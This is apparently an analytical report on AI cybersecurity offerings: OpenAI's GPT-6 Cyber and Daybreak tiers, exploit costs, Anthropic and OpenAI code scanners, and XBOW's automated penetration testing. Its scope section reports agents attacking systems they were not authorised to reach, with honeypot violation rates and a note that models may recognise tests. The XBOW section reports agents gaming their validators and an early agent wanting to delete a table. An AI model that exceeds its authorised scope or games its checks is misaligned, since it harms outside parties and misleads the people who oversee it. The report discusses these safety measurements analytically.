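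Daybreak's admission rules are more open than those of Anthropic's programme, because both of its tiers accept individuals, whereas Anthropic's Red Team tier accepts only organisations. But OpenAI has also become cautious with its strongest models. It first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers because of concern that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, 2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) adds that the rest of Daybreak Red would get the model over the following weeks, and that GPT-5.6-Cyber was only then opening to every Red customer, three months after its launch. Google had also started with vetted defenders when it launched Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The labs' approaches differed widely in April but considerably less by November.

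Anthropic only has to remove filters for approved users, so it released Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5, whereas OpenAI has to train a separate model. GPT-6 Cyber came out nine weeks after Astra, and in the meantime the specialised model in Daybreak Red was still from the previous generation. Some Blue customers already had early access to Astra, so for a while the tier with fewer permissions offered the more capable model.

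### What an exploit costs

The day before it launched GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI published the results of a large search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. In OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, scout and analyst agents look for flaws, and later stages confirm each one, assess whether an attacker could exploit it and write a patch. OpenAI looked for flaws that let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. These flaws are serious, but an attacker first needs another way into the machine.

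The system reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, at an average cost of $1,279 per exploit, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). That average implies a total of about $1.21 million in model fees, including fees for the 776 flaws that the system reproduced but did not exploit. The total works out to about $703 per reproduced flaw.

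In a rough comparison, finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge spent about $5,000 per distinct flaw. They didn't need a full exploit, so the $703 figure is the closer match. The cost per flaw seems to have fallen to about a seventh in 15 months, though the true drop was probably smaller because the finalists often paid to find the same flaw several times.

Fadilpašić reported in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026) that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. If that share applies to the 948, the campaign produced about 632 exploits for flaws not yet discussed in public, at roughly $1,920 each. OpenAI's cost total covers use of the model but not the salaries of the people who designed the system or the cost of training the model.

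The largest omission for an ordinary buyer is probably human review. In June OpenAI had started a programme with Trail of Bits to help open-source maintainers, many of whom were struggling with a growing number of reports. Security engineers in the programme check the findings before maintainers see them, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). At a guess, an engineer costs $1,000 a day and would need half a day for each of the 948 Linux findings. The review would then take one person about two years and cost $474,000, which adds $500 to the price of each exploit.

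If the patches were wrong as often as the hand-checked patches that Diecks describes (20 to 40%), between 190 and 380 of them would be faulty and need more work. OpenAI's newer model may well do better, but someone has to check its patches to find out.

Attackers can skip nearly all of this because they don't need a correct patch or a report that a maintainer will accept. One working exploit may be enough. So $1,279 is closer to what a criminal with an equally good model would pay than to what a defender pays to remove a flaw.

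### Whether customers are buying permission or ability

The completion rates suggest that the general model can already do the work, and that Daybreak Red customers are mainly paying for the Cyber model because it refuses less.

The August results largely support this. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, and on a test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on two other tests. One involved writing clear reports on flaws in a codebase, and OpenAI thinks the Cyber model lost because its reports were sometimes too short. The other was ExploitBench, on which Mythos Preview had done so well. Sol was ahead under the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. The Cyber model also tends to reason at greater length, which makes it more expensive to run.

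Sol did well at building exploits on ExploitBench, although it refuses 98% of advanced requests even without filters. OpenAI doesn't explain this difference. Perhaps the model classifies benchmark tasks as exercises and the refused requests as crimes. Whatever the reason, Sol could already build exploits before OpenAI trained a Cyber version of it.

GPT-6 Cyber's results look more like a gain in ability. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). With the same harness on Linux, it built 948 exploits, compared with Sol's 166. But both comparisons are with models from the previous generation, so they can't separate the effect of security training from the general improvement in Astra, the model GPT-6 Cyber is based on. Sol's refusals may also account for some of the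 gap on Linux.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks. Irregular, a security lab that tested both models, found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. Neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges, although OpenAI rates both as Critical.

Irregular's earlier work shows how much of the gain came from the new generation of models. Its FrontierCyber test has 226 challenges on real systems, grouped by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them and Sol 34, so the new generation solved about two and a half times as many. If Irregular is right that Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are close, the additional security training added much less. This pattern also fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview.

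The Firefox results are stronger evidence that GPT-6 Cyber is useful than that its special training matters. The model found 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated as high severity, and showed that 30 known ones were worse than reported. Mozilla has since fixed many of the new ones. Because Mozilla rated the flaws, the results are stronger evidence than OpenAI's internal tests, but a fair measure of the training would require running Astra on the same code with the same budget.

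The best argument against the permission reading is that many of these customers do long tasks, where small gains in reliability add up. AISI's simulated company network takes 32 steps. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, would finish it in 38% of attempts. At 98% per step, it would finish in 52%. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said that even GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to resolve over weeks of occasional attempts. Atkinson credited both better reasoning and fewer refusals, and OpenAI chose the quotation for its announcement.

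On balance, Daybreak Red's advantage in August was mostly that it refused fewer requests. In November, it probably also handled long tasks somewhat better. A buyer choosing between the tiers would want to know how many advanced requests Astra completes under Daybreak Blue. If Astra refuses as often as Sol did, a penetration tester needs Red even if the two models are similar in ability.

A lower refusal rate is also a fairly easy advantage to copy. Any lab with an equally capable model can reduce refusals by changing its rules or training a more permissive version, as Anthropic did when it opened its tiers to applications in October.

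### Staying within scope

OpenAI also offers an agent that attacks only what the customer has authorised. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* mentions this limit in its first line, alongside the model's ability to find flaws. The announcement came after the Hugging Face breach. A testing firm whose agent attacks an outside company could face a lawsuit or a criminal investigation.

To measure the problem, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot. The model gets a difficult assignment alongside supporting services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of these services counts as a scope violation. The design recreates the situation in the Hugging Face case, where an agent stuck on its real task could make progress by accessing systems it wasn't authorized to use.

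Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber acted outside its permitted bounds in 5.51% of graded runs, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. Neither model had the kind of safety instructions a customer would normally add. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber had no violations.

If each of the 20,000 agents in the Glasswing audit example faced a temptation like the honeypot, about 1,100 would break the rules at the old rate and 14 at the new one. The actual numbers should be lower, since most real tasks are less tempting, but the difference matters because a company can investigate 14 incidents and could hardly cope with 1,100. The improvement also doesn't seem to come from excessive caution, since the same model builds more exploits than its predecessor.

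The result of zero doesn't show that the added instructions helped unless OpenAI used many more than 1,400 runs. The smallest test that could produce a rate of 0.07% has about that many runs and one violation. In a test of that size, a model whose true rate was still 0.07% would commit no violations more than a third of the time.

A deeper problem is that OpenAI built the test after an incident that it already understood. In September it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how that model's honeypot test related to its training and to the breach. The revised card warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should also consider signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. The same caution should apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which is built on Astra. Because OpenAI compared GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-5.6-Cyber,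 the published fall doesn't show how much of the good behaviour came from Astra and how much from the security training.

Scope discipline protects only against the agent's mistakes. If a customer lies about owning a system, a model that follows the customer's scope perfectly will still attack that system. OpenAI relies on vetting and monitoring to catch such customers, which is one reason a better-behaved model still needs a strict application process.

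For honest customers, though, a model that stays within its permitted targets may be worth more than one that scores higher on exploits. Specialist vendors build limits on targets into their harnesses, and customers pay them partly so that they don't have to watch the agents themselves. A model that reliably stays within those limits needs less supervision. *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI planned to pair the model with a security product, as it had paired its GPT models with ChatGPT. OpenAI would then be moving from selling testers access to models that refuse less towards selling the testing itself.

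## Code scanners from the labs and the fall in security shares

On 20 February 2026, nearly seven weeks before it announced Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Code Security, a tool that reads a company's source code, looks for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. The tool was only a limited preview and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model that anyone could buy. Within two trading days CrowdStrike, one of the largest security companies, lost about a sixth of its value, although it doesn't sell code scanning.

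### What the scanner does differently

Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise and Team plans could apply for the preview, and maintainers of open-source software could get free access more quickly. According to Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), the model rechecked each finding and tried to disprove it before anyone saw it, then rated the flaw's severity and its own confidence that the flaw was real. A developer had to approve every patch. Anthropic said its own team had used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source code, some decades old.

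Companies already had static analysis tools for this, which examine code without running it. Most of them compare code with a database of rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026), much as a penetration tester's scanner runs a fixed set of checks. One rule might forbid putting text typed by a visitor straight into a database command, and the tool flags every place where the code breaks that rule.

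Suppose a customer of the web shop orders one bicycle lock and pays $40. One part of the program lets customers change the quantity until the order ships. Another part calculates the refund for a cancelled order by multiplying the price by the quantity. A customer who pays for one lock, changes the order to five and then cancels gets $200 back. Each part looks fine by itself, so a standard rule wouldn't flag either. A scanner can catch the flaw only if it analyzes both parts together and applies the principle that a shop shouldn't refund more than it received.

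Good static analysis tools also follow data from one file to another, and somebody who had thought of this mistake could write a rule for it. With a model, nobody has to think of the mistake first. Rules, however, cost little to run and give the same answer every time. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that a model can report flaws that don't exist, and that an attacker can plant text in the code to mislead it. Neither kind of scanner can check how the shop has set up its servers, so neither can easily show whether an attacker could reach a flaw on the live site.

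### Which shares fell

Anthropic made its announcement at 1 p.m. New York time on a Friday, and the selling began within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). In the table below, that day's figures come from *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers. The following Monday's figures come from the website Circlo and from B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026).

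| Company | Main business | Fall on 20 February | Fall on 23 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | Storing and checking software packages | 24.6% | 5.5% |
| Okta | Managing logins | 8.3% | Over 6% |
| CrowdStrike | Detecting attacks on devices | 7.3% | 9.9% |
| Cloudflare | Delivering and protecting websites | 7.1% | Over 9% |
| Zscaler | Controlling access to company systems | 4.3% | 10.3% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Network security | 1.1% | 2.5% |

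Forrester measured from the opening price, so its figures include any losses from the morning, before the announcement. Security shares were also falling before that day. Slashdot's *Cyber Stocks Slide As Anthropic Unveils 'Claude Code Security'* (2026) quotes a news report that the Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund of such shares, fell by as much as 3.8% on the Friday. That took its loss for the year to 14%, so it must already have been down about 11%. Investors had been worrying about AI and software companies for weeks, and Anthropic's announcement gave them a reason to sell security shares.

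A code scanner posed little threat to most of the companies in the table. CrowdStrike's products watch running computers for signs of an intruder, and Okta's check who is logging in. A company with flawless code would still need both, because an attacker can steal a password or trick an employee. Analysts at Barclays said the selloff "seems incongruent" and that the tool didn't compete with any company they covered, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). J.P. Morgan's analyst called the selloff "relatively indiscriminate".

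The companies that sell code scanning had the most to lose. CSIS names Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck. All four are privately held, so worried investors could not sell their shares on the stock market. GitLab was one of the most similar listed companies, because its developer platform includes code scanning, and its shares fell 8.7% on the Friday.

JFrog is harder to judge. Forrester treats its fall as the clearest signal of the day, arguing that AI agents threaten the specialised controls JFrog sells. Analysts at the investment bank BTIG thought JFrog's products complemented Anthropic's. A scanner that reads a company's own code competes with some of JFrog's security checks, but it doesn't replace the store of packages the company builds its software from. JFrog's loss of a quarter of its value in one day therefore looks excessive.

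CSIS reports that security shares rebounded in the days after the selloff. By the end of April, some of the companies whose shares had fallen were working with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), which announced the product's new name, listed CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne among the companies building the Claude Opus 4.7 model into their products.

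The rebound doesn't show whether the fear was justified for the scanning firms. Snyk and Veracode don't publish quarterly accounts, and CrowdStrike's share price doesn't reveal whether they are losing renewals. Anthropic says that thousands of organisations had used Claude Security to find more than a million vulnerabilities by October. That shows demand, but not how many customers cancelled another product to use it. *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes the security director of Vanta, a compliance software company, as saying that Claude Security had found logic flaws that "none of our other tools had caught". This suggests that some early customers added the scanner to the tools they already used.

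### What bundling changes

Forrester argues that the threat is serious because of how companies buy software. When Amazon and Microsoft entered the security market, they added features to contracts that customers had already signed. Specialists then had to justify a separate bill for something customers seemed to be getting anyway. The bundled feature only had to be good enough. Forrester expects finance directors to notice this before security chiefs do, and says some companies have been paying six-figure sums for rule-based scanning.

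Forrester thinks Anthropic wants companies to trust the code that Claude writes so that they will use Claude to write more of it, and doubts that Anthropic is trying to dominate the code security market. If so, specialists will find it hard to compete, because Anthropic can accept a low profit on scanning if it sells more coding services.

But the bundle isn't free. *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that each user needs a Premium seat on an Enterprise plan and that Anthropic charges for the tokens each scan uses but adds no platform fee. A company that already has the seats still pays for every scan, because the seat fee "covers access only", according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan*.

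At Mythos 5.2 prices, a full audit of the 10-million-line product in the Glasswing example costs $40,000, or $2 for each of its 20,000 files. If developers change 1% of the files each week, checking those files costs $400 a week, or about $21,000 a year. That brings the first-year total to about $61,000, well below a six-figure contract. If coding agents help the developers change 5% of the files each week, the checks cost $104,000 a year and the first-year total is $144,000. A real bill could be much lower, because Claude Security also uses cheaper models and decides how thoroughly to check each change. The bill still grows with the amount of code, though, while a set of rules costs almost nothing to run again.

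Anthropic reduced the initial cost with credits of up to $25,000 a month for two months, which customers had to use by the end of 2026. In this example, the credits would cover the whole first audit if the company spread it over both months.

Much of the benefit of bundling is therefore convenience. An administrator can turn the scanner on without vetting a new supplier or negotiating a new contract, which helps in a large company, where a purchase can take months. But bundling reaches fewer buyers than investors seem to have assumed. In April Anthropic said that Team and Max customers would get access soon, and in October the product was still limited to Enterprise customers.

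A specialist can respond by proving that it finds more flaws. Cornelißen suggests that buyers try a scanner on code whose flaws they already know, and a specialist that beats the bundled product on such a test has a good case for a separate contract. Specialists can also serve customers who won't send their code to a lab. Claude Security doesn't offer zero data retention, under which the supplier keeps nothing, and Anthropic may hold data where the law requires it or to pursue misuse. That could rule the product out for a bank whose code reveals how its internal systems connect.

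It may also be useful to check code with a different model from the one that wrote it. If Claude writes a function based on a mistaken assumption, it may make the same assumption when it checks the function. A different model should help, although a buyer can get one from another lab as easily as from a specialist.

### The rival products

OpenAI was earlier to market with a scanner called Aardvark, which it announced in October 2025. It renamed the scanner Codex Security in March 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Aardvark*. Customers on several paid ChatGPT plans got a free month. TechRadar's *OpenAI releases Codex Security to spot the next big cyber risks* noted that OpenAI did not indicate what the scanner would cost afterwards. By July OpenAI charged by usage, according to *Codex Security CLI* (2026), which gives an example of a scan with a spending limit of 10.

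OpenAI's scanner does more than Anthropic's to prove a flaw. *Codex Security* says the scanner tries to confirm the most likely flaws in an isolated environment before it reports them. In the bicycle lock example, that would mean running the shop's code and producing the $200 refund. Anthropic's Claude Security explains how an attacker could reach the flaw and how to reproduce it, which leaves more for the customer to check.

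OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positives fell by more than 50% during the trial, and that in one case repeated scans of the same code produced 84% less noise. These figures would be more useful with a baseline. A fall from 80 false alarms in every 100 findings to 40 would still waste a lot of a security team's time, whereas a fall from eight to four would make the tool very reliable.

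In July OpenAI published the code of a command-line version of Codex Security, which developers can add to their automated release process. The scanner behind it remained open only to approved customers, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (2026). About five million people a week were using Codex, so the free tool made a security product available to a large group of developers.

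Both labs then moved from occasional scans to continuous checking. In September OpenAI launched a service that reviews each new change and prepares a fix (Daws, *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*, 2026). Claude Security began checking changes continuously in October. In December Anthropic added it to pull requests, where developers review a change before accepting it (Smith, *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*, 2026). The labs were catching up with established scanning companies, which had offered checks at this stage for years.

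Google divides the work between Big Sleep, which looks for flaws, and CodeMender, which repairs them. Forrester says Google moved before OpenAI and Anthropic, and that CodeMender combines the reasoning of Gemini models with traditional program analysis. This combination should suit code security well, since the model can propose a patch and the older techniques can test it.

Microsoft owns GitHub, where many companies keep their code, and GitHub's Autofix suggests fixes for flaws that GitHub's scanner finds. GitHub said in 2024 that about two-thirds of the suggestions needed little or no editing. Microsoft's security division builds Claude into its products, so it both competes with Anthropic and buys from it. Amazon announced AWS Security Agent in December 2025. The agent reviews code and attacks the running application, so it competes with both scanners and penetration testers.

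Start-ups such as AISLE and depthfirst have no popular coding assistant to attach a scanner to, so they depend more on results. Activant Capital's *Cyber Risk is Going to Peak* (2026) reports that AISLE claims 287 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, although AISLE's own page lists 279. AISLE also says it found all three previously unknown flaws in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic's team had found with Mythos. That comparison is AISLE's own, but buyers can look up the catalogue entries. AISLE sells a version that runs entirely inside the customer's systems, which addresses concerns about sending code to a lab.

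### Whether repair protects the specialists

Security vendors often reply that the hard part has always been fixing flaws rather than finding them. In comments quoted by CRN's *Anthropic-OpenAI Race Obscures The Real Cybersecurity Breakdown*, Trey Ford of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd wrote that "the bottleneck was never the AI model." He thought the slow human process of fixing what the models find was the greater problem. Activant, which invests in a start-up that sells automated repair, adds that more computing power speeds up discovery but not the reviews and approvals needed for a repair.

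Anthropic made the same point about Glasswing. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) later gave a measure of the delay, reporting that Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Early users of Claude Security told Anthropic that they cared most about the time from scan to fix. The product now has a button that starts a coding session for a particular flaw. Claude Security also marks the flaw as fixed when a patch arrives and reopens it if the problem comes back.

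So the vendors are probably right about the bottleneck, but that doesn't protect them much. A lab that sells a coding agent is well placed to sell repairs, since writing a patch is ordinary programming. An agent that wrote and maintains new code may be able to find and fix a flaw in it within minutes.

Older software gives specialists a better chance. Forrester argues that most companies won't let an AI system make large changes to old programs without supervision, because a faulty repair can do more damage than the flaw. On the day of Anthropic's launch, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding tool Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and rebuilding a live system. Amazon blamed an employee who had given Kiro too many permissions. A company worried about such accidents may want a separate contract with a specialist that can show which patches are safe to install, even if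 the lab's scanner finds every flaw.

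## XBOW, a specialist that runs on the labs' models

XBOW sells a product that runs penetration tests of web applications without a human tester, using models that it buys from several labs. The tests show whether an attacker could reach a flaw on a live website, which the labs' code scanners can't easily do. Oege de Moor, who created the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, founded the company in January 2024. Some of its main suppliers have since started selling their own security tools.

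### From a web address to a report

A customer gives XBOW an application to test, sets the scope and testing hours, and can add test accounts, documentation or source code. The software then maps the application, listing its pages, forms and login steps. XBOW says that on one job the software found 530 endpoints, the addresses where a program accepts requests, when the customer's team had expected 15 to 30.

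Next, a coordinator decides what to test and in what order, and gives each agent one narrow task. On the bicycle shop's site, one agent might check whether a customer can open a stranger's invoice, while another checks whether the search box passes text straight to the database. Ciccone (2026), in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, explains that XBOW keeps its agents short-lived because a long-running agent accumulates assumptions and gives too much weight to what it saw first. Models also tend to stop after one promising result. The coordinator tracks untested areas and can send a new agent to each.

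A second model reviews each action an agent proposes before the action runs, and XBOW slows down if the site starts to respond slowly. De Moor explained why such safeguards matter in *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, an interview by Sequoia Capital, which has invested in XBOW. He said an early version behaved like an overeager teenager who breaks into a database and then wants to delete a table to show what else is possible. XBOW runs only in the cloud, so the company can make customers prove they own their targets.

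When an agent reports success, a separate check called a validator tries to confirm it. Findings that pass go into the report with a working exploit and a log of the agents' steps. After the customer fixes a flaw, XBOW repeats the attack to see whether it still works.

### Why a model can't approve its own findings

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who works at XBOW, explained why validators are needed at the Black Hat security conference. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about 100 healthy people test positive for every person who has the disease.

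Flaws are rare too. Suppose XBOW's agents try 10,000 ideas on the bicycle shop, 10 of which work, and a model judges every result with 99% accuracy. The model flags about 10 real flaws and 100 false ones, so one finding in eleven is real. If the shop's developers spend an hour on each finding, they waste about 100 hours on false ones. A check that wrongly passed only one result in 100,000 would usually produce no false alarms.

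Letting an agent run commands doesn't remove the problem. Dolan-Gavitt showed a case in which an agent seemed to have stolen a password file from its target but, because of a misplaced quotation mark, had read the one on its own computer. A second model might well have accepted the finding, since the output was a real password file.

XBOW can catch this mistake by planting a canary, a random string too long to guess, in a part of the target that outsiders shouldn't be able to read. An ordinary program then looks for the string in the agent's evidence. The agent's own password file doesn't contain it, so the program rejects the finding.

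When XBOW can't plant anything on a site, it needs other evidence of a flaw. XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* describes a test of Z-Push, an open-source program that synchronises email with phones. An agent flagged a possible way to slip commands into the program's database. XBOW's software sent requests meant to make the database pause, compared the delays with those for harmless requests, and reported the flaw only when the pattern repeated. Such a pause shows that an attacker can control the database, and it doesn't expose or change any data.

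Agents sometimes exploit flaws in the validators themselves. One validator opened a web address supplied by the agent and checked that a certain message appeared. Dolan-Gavitt's team had forgotten to check the type of address, so an agent supplied one that produced the message without any flaw in the target.

Some flaws are also hard for a simple program to check. For the invoice flaw, somebody can open two test accounts and put a canary in one, but this takes manual work. The bicycle lock refund is harder to check because the shop loses $200 but no secret leaks. Ciccone says XBOW checks complex flaws like this against a threat model, a generated description of what an attacker must not be able to do. This is weaker proof than a canary because the description may be wrong. For a buyer who mainly worries about mistakes in business rules, XBOW's promise of proof is therefore a weaker reason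 to choose it.

Even a perfect validator can't determine whether the owner objects to the access it confirms. Many home storage devices, for example, deliberately let their users read any file, so retrieving a canary from one doesn't prove a flaw. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a related problem with weaker models, which often report real crashes that nobody could cause under normal conditions.

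### First place on HackerOne

XBOW's early evidence came from 104 exercises that the company wrote itself. Its system solved 85% of them in 28 minutes. The best of five professional testers got the same score but took 40 hours. XBOW then searched open-source web applications for vulnerabilities and had reported 174 by August 2025, with about 650 more waiting. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest step to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them reports.

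XBOW submitted its findings to bug-bounty programmes on HackerOne, as any researcher could, which let outsiders judge them. It reached first place in the US ranking in June 2025. Waisman (2025) reported in *XBOW on HackerOne* that it also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, and announced that the company would stop competing for rank and concentrate on customers.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says what happened to nearly 1,060 reports:

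| Outcome when XBOW published the figures | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved by the programme | 130 |
| Accepted, but not resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative, with no action needed | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Programmes had decided 886 of these cases and accepted 433, or 49%. Most duplicates are probably real flaws that someone else reported first, and counting them raises the share to 72%. XBOW claims in its article that programme owners confirmed every submission, but its own figures contradict this.

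The other 28% had passed XBOW's checks and the security team review that HackerOne's rules on automated tools required. XBOW says many of the "informative" reports went to programmes that exclude certain types of flaw or third-party software. In those cases, the validator's finding may have been correct but unwanted by the programme. The accepted findings were often serious, though. Over 90 days, programmes rated 885 reports, a third of them as critical or high severity.

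XBOW's first place in the ranking shows it could quickly find many valid flaws on real sites. This is impressive for a system that mostly worked without source code, but the ranking favours volume, and software can test thousands of sites at once. XBOW also built a scoring system to pick the targets with the best return, whereas a customer needs its own website tested whatever the likely return. The ranking also doesn't count the flaws XBOW missed or the cost of finding the ones it reported.

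The campaign also exposed a weakness in how XBOW handled scope. XBOW used language models, with some manual correction, to read each programme's rules, and one programme expelled XBOW because it banned automatic scanners. Paying customers now set the limits in the product's settings, which should make such mistakes less likely.

XBOW raised $75 million in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Automated vulnerability detection startup Xbow nabs $120M* (2026). In March 2026 XBOW (2026) announced another $120 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion. A $35 million extension in May brought XBOW's total funding to more than $270 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $35 Million*. The new investors included some of XBOW's customers and the venture arms of Nvidia, Samsung and the security company SentinelOne, according to XBOW. Customers who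 invest are probably less likely to leave, but their participation makes the round a less independent judgement of the company's value.

### Tests of the labs' models

XBOW tests new models on open-source applications with known flaws. It freezes each application at the vulnerable version, runs the model inside its own harness, and counts the flaws the system misses. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, reports in *GPT-5.5* (2026) that GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%.

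In an application with 100 such flaws, XBOW would miss 10 instead of 40. GPT-5.5 also did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. With the code, GPT-5.5 did so well that the benchmark could no longer usefully measure progress. It needed about half as many steps to log in to a site as the next best model, and it spent less time on attacks that weren't working.

Anthropic invited XBOW to test Mythos Preview in about March 2026, before the public announcement. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes tests by a team of ten. In the main test, the system had 80 actions, such as running a script, to find a flaw and prove that it could exploit it. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models had the source code. GPT-5.5's miss rate was 44% lower than Opus 4.6's, so the two new models look about equal if XBOW measured them the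 same way.

Mythos Preview needed unusually few tokens to find a flaw, but Anthropic had said each would cost five times as much as an Opus token. Ziegler concluded that running GPT-5.5 for longer was often better value. Mythos Preview was best at reading code and finding flaws in software that runs directly on a device. Its judgement was more uneven. It rejected false alarms better than many earlier models, but sometimes rejected real flaws because the evidence didn't match the exact wording of its instructions.

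The same literalness hurt Mythos Preview on a test of judging whether scripts were safe to run on a customer's site. It got 77.8% of the cases right, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. XBOW had tuned the instructions for Haiku, so the comparison is unfair to the other two, but the result still gives XBOW a good reason not to use the strongest model for every job.

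In another experiment, XBOW took away either the source code or the live site. Losing the site hurt results more, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. Ziegler presents this as an argument for XBOW's product. It shows that a model needs a way to try things out on the site, but a coding agent with a browser would have one too. The experiment would support XBOW's harness more strongly if it had compared that harness with a free one.

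SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* generously calls XBOW's Mythos results "independent benchmarking". XBOW is independent of Anthropic, but it sells the tools that its results favor, and it announced a partnership with OpenAI the same day it praised GPT-5.5. AISI also found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding flaws, according to Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). But Mythos Preview was far ahead on the browser flaws in ExploitBench, so XBOW's finding may hold for websites but not for harder targets.

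XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) extended the tests to cheaper models, including Grok 4.5 from xAI, Muse Spark 1.1 from Meta and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* reports that such models now do well on many hacking tasks. Ziegler said that six months earlier an open-weight model would have lost track during a long task, so extra time would not have helped. Now the cheaper models can sometimes outperform a frontier model when given more time for the same money.

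Suppose a frontier model finds a flaw in 90% of attempts and costs $100 per attempt, while a cheap model finds it in 60% and costs $20. Five attempts with the cheap model also cost $100, and at least one succeeds 99% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. More attempts also produce more false claims of success, so the gain depends on a reliable validator to identify the real successes.

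### What the labs control

The price of the model directly affects XBOW's margin. If a $6,000 test read 400 million tokens and wrote 20 million, the model alone would cost $12,500 at the April price of Mythos Preview, more than twice what the customer pays. It would cost $4,000 at the November price of Mythos 5.2, and $800 with a model at a fifth of that price. XBOW also sells testing credits in advance, and AWS Marketplace lists 500 of them, valid for 12 months, for $25,000. If a lab raised its prices during the year, XBOW would have to absorb the increase or switch models. Falling prices have probably helped XBOW so far.

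Labs also decide when XBOW can use a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in its own products on 23 April, but XBOW had to wait for API access before it could offer the model to customers. *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) announced on 3 June, nearly six weeks later, that the model was part of XBOW's product. XBOW may have spent some of that time on its own testing.

On the day of OpenAI's release, Waisman and de Moor (2026) criticised the restrictions on Mythos in *GPT-5.5*, calling them a "private club" that shut out small companies and hospitals. They compared the club to an invitation-only mailing list that software vendors used to share flaws around 2000, and which leaked. XBOW had by then been testing Mythos Preview for several weeks at Anthropic's invitation. The objection may be right, but XBOW also had a commercial interest in it, because a tester with early access can't put the model into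 its product.

The clearest limit on a business like XBOW's is Anthropic's rule that users of a product built on Mythos can't direct the model or see its raw output. XBOW's customers choose the targets, and the company advertises that every finding comes with a working exploit and a full log of the agents' decisions. To build on Mythos, XBOW would probably have to remove some of what makes its reports convincing or get an exception from Anthropic, which sells Claude Security.

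OpenAI's rules are currently less of an obstacle, but Codex Security and the product planned around GPT-6 Cyber bring OpenAI closer to XBOW's business. Amazon sells XBOW's credits on its marketplace but also has its own testing agent. HackerOne, where XBOW became known, says it has built a harness for validating flaws and used it to compare lab models.

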